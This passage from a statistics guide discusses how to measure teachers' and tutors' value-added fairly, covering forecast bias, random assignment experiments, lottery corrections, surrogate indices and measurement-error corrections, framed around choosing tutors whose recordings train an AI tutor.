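Getting from there to the size of b takes one more assumption, because the slope depends on how b is related to skill:

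$$1 - B = \frac{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_{ub}}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_b^2 + 2\sigma_{ub}}$$

where σ<sub>ub</sub> is the covariance of skill and bias. If they are unrelated, a slope of 0.85 means that the variance of b is 18% of the variance of true effects. If their correlation is −0.3, as one study of North Carolina teachers estimated, the figure is about a third. Rothstein's summary is a range of 10 to 35%, which in the tutoring example would be an SD of 0.05 to 0.09. With no assumption about the correlation, the range widens to between 4 and 100%.

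Even 18% is enough to misjudge many teachers. Rothstein calculated that with unlimited data, more than a quarter of the teachers who appeared to be in the bottom tenth wouldn't belong there. The share would be more than a third with the correlation of −0.3, and nearly half with three years of realistically noisy data. The same rates apply to the top tenth.

### The reply

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in a reply also titled *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, argued that the test on previous scores fails even when there is no bias. Suppose a school's maths results are unusually good in 1993 because the exam happens to suit its curriculum. That year's fourth graders enter fifth grade in 1994 with high previous scores, and a fifth-grade teacher who was at the school in 1993 gets a higher value-added estimate. If this teacher leaves after 1994, the fifth grade's predicted value-added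 falls in 1995. Its pupils' previous scores also fall, because the new fifth graders took the fourth-grade exam in an ordinary year. The new pupils are just as able, so comparing the fifth-grade results of 1994 and 1995 still correctly measures the effect of the change in teachers.

To confirm this, they simulated schools that assigned pupils to teachers at random. The design correctly gave a slope of about 1 for current scores, but the slope for previous scores was 0.138, close to what Rothstein had found in North Carolina. In a 2016 paper on lagged outcomes (results from before the pupils had the teacher), they had already used theory and simulations to show that Rothstein's 2010 test can also find bias where there is none.

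A simulation shows only that the pattern could be harmless. To provide evidence that it was, the reply used data from real schools and removed the teachers most likely to cause the pattern. Some had moved up a grade with their pupils, so those pupils' earlier scores had helped determine the teacher's rating. Others had changed grade within a school, so the school's good and bad years had affected their ratings too.

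| | Slope for current scores | Slope for previous scores |
|---|---|---|
| New York, all teachers | 0.957 | 0.171 |
| New York, without teachers who followed their pupils | 0.923 | 0.052 |
| New York, without anyone who changed grade within a school | 0.968 | 0.031 |
| Los Angeles, all teachers | 1.030 | 0.268 |
| Los Angeles, without anyone who changed grade within a school | 0.963 | 0.049 |

If better teachers had arrived together with better pupils, removing the link to previous scores should have substantially lowered the slope for current scores, but the slope hardly changed. This result, which comes from two cities, is the best evidence in the reply.

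Chetty and colleagues also objected to assigning an average rating to teachers whose ratings were missing. Teachers at the same school tend to resemble one another, with a correlation of about 0.2, so a weak teacher's replacement is likely to be weaker than average. If the replacement's rating is missing and the analyst fills in the average, the model predicts an improvement that does not occur, which lowers the slope. In their simulation, this alone lowered a true slope of 1 to 0.93. In schools where no ratings were missing, the slope was 0.990 in New York, 1.081 in North Carolina and 0.973 in Los Angeles.

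Rothstein answered some of these points by noting that in North Carolina, staff changes also coincided with changes in pupils' ethnicity and eligibility for free lunches, which luck on an exam could not have caused. But that link was small, and it disappeared once the missing classrooms were included. Chetty and his colleagues had found no such link with parents' income in New York. Rothstein considered the estimates from schools with complete records imprecise and noted that they didn't allow for changes affecting a whole school in a given year, which had mattered in the main North Carolina analysis.

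The reply makes it hard to treat the link with previous scores as proof of bias, but it doesn't prove that the slope is 1. Filling in average ratings probably exaggerates the bias, and leaving classrooms out may hide some of it, so the true value could easily lie between the two sides' estimates.

### A fair average and a wrong name

Estimates for individual people can be wrong even when forecast bias is zero. Suppose the tutoring company assigns the pupils with the least home support to its best tutors. Home support still has an SD of 0.08 between tutors, but its correlation with skill is now −0.53. The slope is (0.0225 − 0.0064) / (0.0225 + 0.0064 − 0.0128) = 1, so forecast bias is zero. Yet the estimates for about a third of the tutors are off by more than 0.08, which is over half an SD of true skill, and more data won't correct these errors.

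The overestimates and underestimates still cancel out in any group of tutors that the company picks by its estimates. They didn't cancel out when home support was unrelated to skill. The top 20 tutors then appeared to be worth 0.30 but were worth 0.23, because their pupils had extra home support worth 0.07.

Chetty and colleagues call an exact cancellation a "knife-edge" case, and argue that if a model fixed in advance shows no forecast bias, it probably has no bias for individual teachers either. But no one can measure forecast bias exactly, and with a correlation of −0.3 between skill and bias, even their own slope of 0.974 would imply that the variance of the bias is 13% of the variance of true effects. In their 2017 reply, they say that the staff-change design can't measure errors about individual teachers and that measuring them will require new designs.

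For choosing whom to imitate, forecast bias is the one that matters. The average true effect of the top tenth, when the estimates follow a normal distribution, is

$$1.755 \times (1 - B) \times \text{SD of the estimates}$$

The company can calculate the SD of its shrunken estimates from its own records, so B is the only unknown. The formula has no separate term for errors about individuals.

Low forecast bias doesn't guarantee a good selection, however. When the company sent its least supported pupils to its best tutors, forecast bias was zero, but the SD of the estimates fell to 0.127 and the chosen tutors had an average true effect of 0.22. When home support was unrelated to skill, forecast bias was 22%, yet the average true effect was slightly higher, at 0.23. Multiplying every estimate by 0.78 would have removed that bias without changing the top 20. The company can use forecast bias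 to decide how far to discount the gain it expects, but the quality of its selection depends on how well the estimates rank the tutors.

Sorting could also affect what the AI tutor learns. If the chosen tutors have unusually well-supported pupils, the recordings will show teaching that suits them. A tutor may set long exercises because someone at home will check them, and a policy that copied this might fail with pupils who have no such help. Forecast bias measures how much the chosen tutors helped the pupils they had, so it wouldn't reveal this problem.

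### Where the two sides stand

The two sides agree on most of the numbers. Data from New York, Los Angeles and North Carolina gave similar results, and each side reproduced the other's main calculations. Chetty and his colleagues say that by every estimate, including Rothstein's, at least 86% of the predicted differences between teachers are real effects on scores. They don't think it matters much for policy whether the figure is 86%, 93% or 96%. Rothstein prefers a figure of 85%, which is barely different, but thinks the bias it implies is too large for decisions about individual teachers' jobs.

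The researchers still disagree about how to treat teachers with missing ratings, whether to adjust for previous scores, how large the errors are for individual teachers, and whether teachers with high value-added improve their pupils' adult lives.

The disagreement matters little for the tutoring company. If bias is unrelated to skill and the company has unlimited data, its top 20 tutors would have an average true effect of 0.26 with a slope of 0.974, and 0.24 with Rothstein's 0.85. Having only one year of results matters much more, since noise alone reduces the average to 0.18. If sorting among its tutors resembled sorting among schoolteachers, the company would do better to worry about noise first.

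Private tutoring may not resemble New York's schools, though. In those schools, 85% of the variation in teachers' value-added was within schools, while families mostly chose between schools, so they had little chance to pick the better teachers. Families who hire a tutor can often choose the person directly, and a fully booked tutor can turn difficult pupils away. Rothstein also warns that teachers who know their ratings count will try to avoid classes that might lower them. A company avoids that last problem if it selects from recordings made before anyone knew about the selection.

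The company could in principle run the staff-change test on itself by checking how a branch's results change when one tutor replaces another. Chetty and his colleagues suggest using the method in other professions. But even with tens of thousands of teachers, the standard errors in these studies were between 0.02 and 0.04, so 200 tutors would provide far too few moves to tell a slope of 0.85 from a slope of 1.

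## Assigning tasks at random to compare demonstrators fairly

The tutoring company can assign pupils to tutors at random, which researchers working from school records cannot do. Random assignment gives every tutor the same chance of getting well-supported pupils. It can also test existing value-added estimates, as three experiments have done for schoolteachers.

### Three experiments in American schools

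Kane and Staiger (2008), in *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement*, estimated teachers' value-added from four years of ordinary classes in Los Angeles, then tested the estimates on new classes. For each pair of teachers in the same grade, the principal drew up two class lists that either teacher could take. The school district then decided at random whether to swap them. As in the staff-change studies, unbiased estimates would give a slope of 1.

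The principals of 19 of the 97 eligible pairs withdrew on the day of the swap. The district had swapped the lists for 10 of those pairs and not for the other 9, which does not suggest that the principals were reacting to the draw. Such a reaction would have spoiled the experiment.

*Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013) describes a much larger experiment in six school districts, part of the Measures of Effective Teaching project. The researchers rated teachers using a combination of value-added, lesson observations and pupil surveys. They grouped teachers of the same grade and subject at the same school into blocks, and assigned class lists at random within each block. Many pupils ended up with a different teacher anyway, because they moved, because staff changed classes or because the school didn't follow the random assignment.

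Comparing pupils by the teacher they actually had would reintroduce sorting, since the switches were probably not random. Kane and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on the random draw. Assigning pupils to a teacher rated 0.10 higher gave them an actual teacher rated only 0.029 higher on average. If their scores rose by 0.028, the slope for actual teachers would be 0.028 / 0.029, or just under 1.

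*An Evaluation of Bias in Three Measures of Teacher Quality* (Bacher-Hicks, Chin and colleagues, 2017) reports a smaller experiment with 1,177 pupils and better compliance.

| Experiment | Size | Pupils who kept their assigned teacher | Slope, maths (standard error) | Slope, English (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2003–05 | 78 pairs of classes | 85% | 0.85 (0.18) | 0.99 (0.28) |
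| Six districts, 2010–11 | 1,181 teachers | 27% to 66%, by district | 1.04 (0.14) | 0.70 (0.21) |
| Four East Coast districts, 2012–13 | 66 teachers | 71% | 0.85 (0.23) | not tested |

The Los Angeles slopes compare pupils by assigned teacher, so they should fall slightly below 1 even without bias.

Bacher-Hicks and colleagues pooled the three maths results and got a slope of 0.946, with a standard error of 0.098, so the true slope is probably between 0.75 and 1.14. A forecast bias above 25% is therefore unlikely, but the result is consistent with both the 2.6% that Chetty and colleagues found and the 15% that Rothstein prefers. The experiments avoid the assumptions the two sides dispute, but they are too small to show which side is right.

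The results confirm that the adjustments matter. When Kane and colleagues rated teachers without adjusting for pupils' earlier scores or background, the slope for the two subjects together was 0.23 instead of 0.955. When they made these adjustments but didn't shrink the estimates, the slope was 0.43, so the unshrunk estimates exaggerated the differences between teachers more than twofold.

### What the experiments leave untested

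All three experiments compared teachers within the same school. Kane and colleagues couldn't move pupils or teachers between schools, and say that their results don't apply to comparisons between teachers at different schools. Families may have different reasons for choosing a school than a principal has for assigning classes.

Protik and Glazerman (2015), in *Validating Value-Added Measures of Teacher Performance*, used an experiment that randomised across schools. They detected no bias for elementary teachers. For middle-school teachers, value-added didn't predict later performance at all, but the estimates were so imprecise that this could be chance. So there is little experimental evidence that a company can use value-added to compare tutors from different branches fairly.

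Even within schools, the experiments covered only teachers whom principals considered interchangeable. This mostly excluded specialists, such as teachers of pupils with special needs. Pupils had also been sorted less among the participating teachers than among their colleagues. In the six districts, lasting differences between teachers in their pupils' earlier maths scores had a standard deviation of 0.30 among participants and 0.44 among other teachers at the same schools.

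The results also apply mainly to the next exam. In Los Angeles, the maths slope fell from 0.85 in the year of the experiment to 0.36 a year later and 0.03 the year after that. Other outcomes may be harder to adjust for. *Validating Teacher Effects on Students' Attitudes and Behaviors* (Blazar, 2018) found that some estimates of these effects remained badly biased when checked against random assignment. So a method that works for exam scores may not work if the company wants an AI tutor that builds pupils' confidence.

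### Combining a few lotteries with many ordinary results

A company that can randomise only some assignments can use those to correct comparisons based on the rest. Angrist, Hull and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Lotteries for School Value-Added*, did this for schools in Boston, where popular schools use lotteries to choose among applicants with equal priority. They had data on about 28,000 sixth graders at 51 schools, 28 of which had usable lotteries.

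Angrist and colleagues first used the lotteries to test ordinary value-added estimates. The slope was 0.86, with a standard error of 0.075, so the estimates were fairly accurate on average. But when they checked each lottery separately, the predictions missed by more than chance could explain. The average also depended heavily on the lotteries for charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Without those lotteries, the slope was only 0.55.

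The correction treats each school's ordinary estimate as the sum of its true effect, a bias and some noise. A lottery result has no such bias but is much noisier, because it uses only pupils whose place depended on the draw. It also measures a difference between schools, since pupils who lose the draw go elsewhere. The method compares the two kinds of estimate across schools with lotteries to estimate how large the biases tend to be and how they relate to true effects. It then uses those findings to correct every school's ordinary estimate, and where a school has a lottery, it averages the corrected estimate with the lottery result.

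In a simple case, where the ordinary estimates have no noise and all averages are zero, the combined estimate for a tutor would be

$$\hat{u}_j = w\,\ell_j + (1-w)(1-B)\,a_j, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_u^2(1-R^2)}{\sigma_u^2(1-R^2) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error in } \ell_j)}$$

Here, a is the ordinary estimate, ℓ is the estimate from randomly assigned pupils, B is forecast bias and R² is the share of the variance in true effects that the ordinary estimates explain. In the example with sorting on home support, B is 0.22 and R² is 0.78. Suppose a tutor has an ordinary estimate of +0.30 but scores +0.10 with 25 randomly assigned pupils. The ordinary estimate shrinks to 0.23, the random result gets a weight of 0.26, and the combined estimate is 0.20. If the +0.10 came from 100 pupils, its weight would be 0.58 and the combined estimate 0.16. A tutor with the same ordinary estimate and no randomly assigned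 pupils would stay at 0.23.

That last figure depends on Angrist and colleagues' assumption that biases follow the same distribution at schools with and without lotteries. A company that assigned students at random only to its junior tutors would be using the biases it found for them to correct its estimates for senior tutors, whom parents may choose for different reasons. It would do better to pick the tutors for the trial at random.

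In simulations based on the Boston data, combining the lottery results with the ordinary estimates reduced mean squared error by 30%. Replacing the lowest-ranked school with an average one raised the affected pupils' scores by 0.24 SD when the ranking used the ordinary estimates, 0.32 SD with the combined estimates, and 0.37 SD with perfect knowledge. The ordinary estimates thus provided most of the possible benefit, and adding the lottery results provided more than half of the rest.

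*Credible School Value-Added with Undersubscribed School Lotteries* (Angrist, Hull and colleagues, 2024) later proposed another approach, which adjusts for each pupil's probability of assignment to each school. If two pupils with the same probabilities are assigned to different schools, the difference in assignment is due to chance. The method assumes that their decisions whether to accept the places are also unrelated to how well they would do. A company whose software matches pupils to tutors partly at random could use this method if it stores the probabilities when it makes each match.

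### Random allocation within blocks

To collect new demonstrations, the company could sort incoming pupils into blocks by subject, entry score and the hours they are free. If a block contains eight pupils and four suitable tutors with two places each, the software assigns the pupils to tutors at random. Before the random assignment, a manager removes any pupil who needs a particular tutor. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues did the same for about 7% of the pupils in their classes and left them out of the comparison. The company should record both the assigned tutor and the actual one, so that it can account for later switches.

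Random assignment alone makes the comparison fair, but entry scores are still worth collecting because they reduce noise. In the six-district experiment, leaving out pupils' earlier scores and background raised the standard error from 0.123 to 0.262. Offsetting that increase would take more than four times as many pupils.

Random allocation also improves the recordings, because each tutor's sessions then cover the same mix of pupils within a block. Without it, the best tutors' recordings would show mostly well-supported pupils.

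### Why demonstrators need shared cases

Random assignment within a block only lets us compare the tutors in that block. Suppose the company randomises separately in a northern and a southern branch, and the northern pupils do better. The cause could be better tutors or better pupils. Adding 0.1 to every northern tutor's estimated effect and subtracting 0.1 from every northern pupil's would fit the results equally well, so more data from separate branches can't distinguish the two explanations.

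Cheng, Ho and Schorfheide (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility*, study this problem with a model that, leaving out background characteristics, is

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_{j(i,t)} + u_{it}$$

where α<sub>i</sub> is the ability of pupil i, β<sub>j(i,t)</sub> is the effect of the tutor who teaches that pupil in period t, and u is noise. If a pupil has tutor A in one term and tutor B in the next, subtracting one result from the other removes α and leaves the difference between the tutors. If another pupil has B and then C, the company can compare A with C through B. The model can separate tutors from pupils only if such chains connect all the tutors.

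A connection that depends on very few pupils is almost as bad as none. If u has an SD of 0.5, one pupil who studies in both branches gives an estimate of the gap between two tutors with a standard error of 0.71, nearly five times the SD of tutors' skill. If the company already knows how tutors compare within each branch, the standard error of the gap between the branches is about 0.10 with 50 such pupils and 0.05 with 200. Economists call the shortage of such links limited mobility.

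Cheng and colleagues respond with a form of shrinkage, which adds some bias but greatly reduces noise. Their method also allows for sorting, by letting the effects of a pupil and a teacher correlate more strongly the more often the two are matched. When they applied it to schools in North Carolina, they found significant sorting between pupils and teachers, and the ranking of teachers depended on the estimator. Someone choosing the top tenth from weakly linked data could therefore get a different list from each reasonable method.

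Links can also mislead if pupils change tutors for a reason. When Kane and Staiger gave each pupil a separate fixed effect, the slope in maths was 1.86, so the model's predictions understated the differences between teachers by nearly half. One likely reason is that schools place pupils by their recent results, which a fixed effect can't capture. The company should therefore also choose its links at random. It could have a random tenth of its pupils change tutors halfway through the year, some of them to an online tutor from the other branch. That would give 500 linking pupils a year, or five for every two tutors, but the company would need a separate test for each half of the year.

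Giving the same task to several demonstrators is easier in some kinds of work than in others. An experimenter can reset a robot's workspace so that every operator starts from the same arrangement of objects, and a support firm can give the same written question to 20 agents. It is harder in tutoring, because once one tutor has taught a pupil fractions, another tutor can't start with that pupil from the same point.

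### How many cases each person needs

Once assignment is random and the demonstrators are well linked, the remaining problem is noise. If we ignore class-wide shocks, the reliability with n cases per person is σ<sub>u</sub>² / (σ<sub>u</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²/n). Solving for n gives

$$\text{cases per person} = \frac{\text{reliability}}{1-\text{reliability}} \times \frac{\text{case variance}}{\text{skill variance}}$$

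In the tutoring example, the case variance is 0.6² = 0.36 and the skill variance is 0.15² = 0.0225, a ratio of 16. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 therefore requires 4 × 16 = 64 pupils per tutor.

| Reliability | Pupils per tutor | Pupils for 200 tutors | Average true effect of the chosen 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 3,200 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 12,800 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 144 | 28,800 | 0.25 |

At 25 pupils a year, a tutor needs just over two and a half years to teach 64. Teaching 144 would take more than twice as long and add about 0.01 to the result. Assigning 64 pupils to each tutor at random gives slightly more than the 0.23 that would come from an unlimited number of ordinary results, in which pupils are sorted by home support.

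Because the formula leaves out class-wide shocks, the company should assign pupils individually rather than as a class, and spread them over several exams. With the shocks assumed earlier, 64 pupils taught in one year would give a reliability of only 0.59. Without entry scores, the case variance would be about 1, and a reliability of 0.8 would require 178 pupils per tutor. In a trade where the SD of case difficulty is only twice the SD of skill, 16 cases would be enough.

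### Where randomising is costly or wrong

Random assignment can deprive people of something they need. In Denver, some blocks in the six-district experiment mixed teachers certified to teach Spanish-speaking pupils with teachers who weren't. The schools couldn't follow the random assignments there, because those pupils could have ended up with a teacher who didn't speak Spanish. Separate blocks for each qualification would have avoided the problem. A hospital that wanted to copy its best surgeons would likewise have to assign patients at random only among surgeons qualified for the operation.

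It is a good general rule to randomise only among people the manager considers equally suitable for the case, as the principals required. In the manager's judgement, the draw then leaves nobody worse off. When a popular tutor has more applicants than places, a lottery may even be the fairest way to choose. Some firms need no experiment because they already assign tasks roughly at random, like the software company whose support chats went to whichever agent was free.

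For a tutoring company, the main obstacle may be that parents who pay for a tutor expect to choose one. The company could offer a discount to families who accept a randomly assigned tutor, but the results would then describe only the kind of family that takes the discount. It could also halve the number of pupils needed by using results from its usual assignments to rule out the bottom half of its tutors, then randomly assigning 64 pupils to each of the other 100. This would risk excluding some good tutors whose usual pupils get little help at home.

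Using simulated pupils would not put any child's education at risk, and every tutor could teach the same ones. But simulated pupils don't sit an exam a year later, so the company would need another way to judge the sessions.

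## Choosing before the final outcomes arrive

Random assignment addresses sorting, and more pupils reduce noise, but the exam is still a year away. Suppose the company recorded its tutors this autumn and wants to train the AI tutor in January. It can wait for the exam or judge the tutors by a proxy outcome, such as a December quiz.

### When a proxy beats waiting

Suppose the company picks its top 20 tutors by some score, and ρ is the correlation between that score and the tutors' true effects on the exam. If both follow normal distributions, the average true effect of the chosen tutors is

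$$1.755 \times 0.15 \times \rho$$

For one year of exam results, ρ is the square root of the reliability, √0.48 = 0.69. If the company could measure each tutor's effect on the quiz perfectly, ρ for the quiz would be the correlation between tutors' effects on the quiz and their effects on the exam. The rest of the formula is the same for both scores, so the quiz would give a better selection only if this correlation exceeded 0.69. To beat three years of exam results, it would have to exceed √0.73, or 0.86.

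Real quizzes are noisy, so we also have to multiply ρ by the square root of the quiz's reliability. If the true effects have a correlation of 0.9 but the quiz is as noisy as the exam, ρ is 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62. The chosen tutors then have an average true effect of 0.16, compared with 0.18 if the company waits. Choosing by the quiz would be better than waiting if the quiz's reliability were above 0.59, which the company might reach by testing pupils on several different days.

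Losing 0.02 may be acceptable if it saves a year. The company can also train on the quiz's selection in January and retrain when the exam results come in. The quiz is still useful then. A perfectly measured proxy with a correlation of 0.6 is worse than one year of exam results, but the best combination of the two gives an average true effect of 0.20, provided that their errors are unrelated.

### The surrogate index

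A company with several early measures, such as quizzes, homework and attendance, has to decide how much weight to give each. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses old data to set these weights. In the paper, a "surrogate" is an early outcome that stands in for a later one.

The company starts with earlier pupils whose early measures and exam results it already knows, and fits a regression that predicts the exam score from the early measures and the pupil's background. It then applies the same regression to this year's pupils, who haven't taken the exam yet. The predicted exam score is called the surrogate index. The company compares the average index of each tutor's pupils with that of similar pupils. Suppose 1 SD more on the quiz predicts 0.5 SD more on the exam, and 1 SD more homework predicts another 0.2 SD. If a tutor's pupils are 0.20 SD ahead on the quiz and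 0.10 SD ahead on homework, the tutor's estimated effect on the exam is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12 SD.

In general, with S for the early measures, X for background and Y for the final outcome, the estimated effect of having a given tutor is

$$\hat\tau = E[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{this tutor}] - E[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{other tutors}], \qquad \mu(S,X) = E[Y \mid S,X,\text{old data}]$$

after adjusting for differences in background between the two groups. This equals the true effect under three assumptions:

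- *Unconfoundedness*: among pupils with the same background, who gets which tutor has nothing to do with how well they would have done anyway. Random assignment guarantees this.
- *Surrogacy*: once we know a pupil's early measures and background, knowing the tutor tells us nothing more about the exam. A tutor who builds stamina for long papers, which a short quiz doesn't test, breaks this assumption.
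- *Comparability*: the early measures predict the exam in the same way for the new pupils as for the old ones. A new syllabus could break this.

Surrogacy can fail even when a tutor affects the exam only through the quiz. Suppose motivated pupils do better on both, so only 0.3 of the regression's 0.5 coefficient is the effect of what the quiz measures. A tutor who raises quiz scores by 0.20 then raises exam scores by 0.06, but the regression predicts 0.10. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns of this kind of overestimate, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for cases with hidden causes like motivation.

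The company can't check these assumptions with the data the method uses, because the old data don't record the tutor and the new data don't include the exam. It can limit one source of error by assuming that no tutor has an effect of more than 0.05 that bypasses the early measures. Athey and colleagues show that the resulting error is then at most 0.05 too. Without such a limit, if the outcome could take any value, the data are consistent with an effect of any size.

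### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s, for which they had nine years of employment records. In Riverside county, the programme had randomly assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to training and 1,040 to a control group. Over the nine years, training raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers then tried to estimate that effect using only Riverside's early results, with 13,725 people in three other counties as the old data.

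| Quarters of early results | Effect on employment so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the simple early effect was nearly twice the nine-year average, while the index was close to that average. The index came this close even though Riverside pushed people to take any job they could find, while the other counties put more emphasis on training. Its standard error was also 35% smaller than that of the nine-year results, because the index leaves out variation in later employment that the early records don't predict.

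But without the later records, no one could have known that six quarters would be enough and three would not. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of which early measures have worked for which kinds of programme. A tutoring company could start its own using records of pupils from past years.

How much the index improves on a simple proxy also depends on what the company wants it for. If the December quiz made every tutor's effect look twice as large as it was, the company would expect too much but would still choose the same 20 tutors. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, which often have to judge a change from a week or two of data. The participants mostly judged a proxy by whether it led to the same decision as the final outcome would, which is an easier test than getting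 the size of the effect right. They found it hard to improve on the short-run version of the outcome they cared about, which for the company would be a mock exam.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for deciding which customers to target. A rule based on a surrogate index did well when judged by revenue over 18 months, whereas rules based directly on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. The index also did about as well as a rule based on actual 18-month revenue, though the paper reports that this comparison had little statistical power.

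### A better quiz and a worse exam

A proxy can also improve while the final outcome gets worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and it can arise when a tutor raises the proxy for the pupils whose final outcomes depend on it least.

Suppose a tutor has 15 strong pupils, who will do well on the exam almost regardless of how they are taught, and 10 struggling ones. The tutor teaches at a pace that suits the strong pupils but is too fast for the others to follow.

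| | Effect on quiz | Exam effect per unit of quiz effect | Effect on exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 secure pupils | +0.40 | 0.1 | +0.04 |
| 10 struggling pupils | −0.20 | 1.0 | −0.20 |
| Average of all 25 | +0.16 | | −0.06 |

If the old data contain the same mix of pupils, a regression with a single slope would estimate that slope at about 0.46 and predict that the tutor raises exam scores by 0.07. The true effect is −0.06. The company can avoid this mistake by estimating separate slopes for pupils who were struggling when they arrived and those who weren't, but only if it tested them on entry.

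Such reversals seem to be rare on online platforms. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. An earlier version of that analysis, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), concludes that running more and shorter experiments is worth the loss in reliability. The participants thought published accounts exaggerate how common reversals are, because a reversal makes a better story.

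The exceptions are still worrying for anyone selecting teachers, because several involve quality. Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users with fewer of its quality checks, such as the one against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube, by contrast, demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it rose above the comparison group's. Similarly, pupils whose tutor gives answers away might finish more exercises this week but be able to do fewer next summer.

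### Do good teachers change adult lives?

If the company wants its pupils to do well later in life, the exam is itself only a proxy, and the gains it measures may not last. In the Los Angeles experiment, the gains in maths had almost vanished two years later.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff nevertheless found a link between value-added and adult outcomes in a second 2014 paper, which used tax records to follow New York pupils into college and work. According to figures that Rothstein reprints, one year with a teacher 1 SD higher in value-added was associated with a chance of being in college at age 20 that was 0.82 percentage points higher, and with about $350 more in annual earnings at 28 (standard error $92). Fading test scores don't rule this out, since a teacher who raises scores may also teach habits that last longer than the maths.

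Rothstein objects that the link may come from the pupils' families. Schools with high value-added teachers also tend to have better-off pupils, and family background predicts whether pupils go to college much better than it predicts a single year's progress in maths. Value-added could therefore be an almost unbiased measure of teachers' effects on test scores and still be a misleading measure of their long-run effects.

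North Carolina's records don't cover pupils' adult lives, so Rothstein used outcomes from the end of high school. At first the results resembled New York's. Having a teacher one standard deviation higher in value-added was associated with a rise of 0.60 percentage points in the share of pupils planning to attend college. Controlling directly for differences between teachers' pupils reduced this to 0.36, and reduced the estimates for all five outcomes by 14% to 45%. The staff-change estimate for college plans was 0.61, but fell to 0.41 after adjusting for pupils' previous scores. With that adjustment, none of the five staff-change estimates differed significantly from zero.

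Chetty and colleagues reply that previous scores are a bad control here for the same reason as in the dispute over test-score bias. They concede that their ordinary regressions rely on "a very strong assumption" about what the controls capture, but point out that their analysis of staff changes in New York, which doesn't rely on that assumption, produced a similar estimate for college attendance, 0.86 points. They also say that North Carolina's sample is too small. They are right about this, because the adjusted estimate of 0.41 has a standard error of 0.24, which makes it compatible with both no effect and an effect as large as New York's.

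Value-added probably predicts something about later life, but the size of the link is uncertain. A company choosing tutors needs the correlation between tutors' effects on the exam and their effects on later life, which can't be calculated from the slope alone. For example, a slope of 0.82 would mean a correlation of 0.41 if the SD of teachers' total effects on college attendance were 2 points, and 0.82 if it were 1 point.

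Kirabo Jackson's *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018) estimated ninth-grade teachers' effects on test scores and on behaviour, measured by absences, suspensions, grades and progress to the next year. Teachers who improved behaviour were often not the ones who raised scores, and effects on behaviour predicted high-school completion better than effects on scores did. Using both measures instead of scores alone more than doubled the predictable variance in teachers' long-run effects. Since the gain from selection depends on the square root of that variance, a company that cared about such outcomes could gain at least 40% more by recording behaviour as well as scores.

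### Measuring the link with noisy scores

To find out how well tutors' exam effects predict their later effects, a researcher would ideally regress long-term outcomes on the true exam effects, but has only noisy estimates of them. Using the raw estimates makes the link look too weak. With a reliability of 0.48, the estimated slope is 48% of its true value. Many economists use shrunken estimates instead. If every tutor's estimate is equally noisy, shrinkage multiplies each one by 0.48, which restores the slope to its true value.

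Two papers that first appeared in 2025 seem to disagree about what happens when some estimates are noisier than others. Xie (2025), in *Automatic Inference for Value-Added Regressions*, proves that shrinkage still corrects the slope and that the usual standard errors remain valid. Chen, Gu and Kwon (2026), in *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression*, argue that shrinkage generally doesn't correct the slope.

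Both results are correct because they rest on different assumptions. Xie assumes that the noise in a teacher's estimate is unrelated to the teacher's skill, and that the number of pupils is unrelated to anything else that affects the long-term outcome. Chen and colleagues ask what happens without such assumptions.

Suppose 100 tutors have 75 pupils each, and 20% of their effect on the exam lasts for two years. Another 100 tutors have 5 pupils each, and because they know their pupils better, 60% of their effect lasts. The two groups are equally skilled on average and equally varied in skill. Across all tutors, regressing the two-year effect on the true exam effect gives a slope of 0.40. Ignoring class-wide shocks, the slope is 0.15 with raw estimates of the exam effect and 0.29 with shrunken estimates. The shrunken estimates still give too low a slope because shrinkage keeps most of the variation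 among tutors with 75 pupils and removes most of it among tutors with 5, so the regression mainly reflects the tutors with 75.

Chen and colleagues recommend an older correction, which removes the noise from the variance of the raw estimates:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, \bar r)}{\mathrm{Var}(\bar r) - \text{average noise variance}}$$

Here Y is a tutor's average long-term outcome and r̄ is the raw estimate. In the example, this gives the correct slope of 0.40, but it can be less precise than shrinkage when Xie's assumptions hold. In one of Xie's simulations, with 1,000 teachers and 20 pupils each, shrinkage fitted to each teacher's own noise gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true slope 93% of the time. The intervals contained it 91% of the time with a single shrinkage factor for everyone, which amounts to the older correction, and 0% of the time with the raw estimates.

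Chen and colleagues found that the two methods gave noticeably different results in a study of how patent examiners affect citations, where the noise in an examiner's estimate helped to predict the outcome. The methods nearly agreed in a study of teachers' pay in a low-income country. A company could calculate both slopes and, if they differ, check whether tutors with few pupils differ from the rest in other ways.

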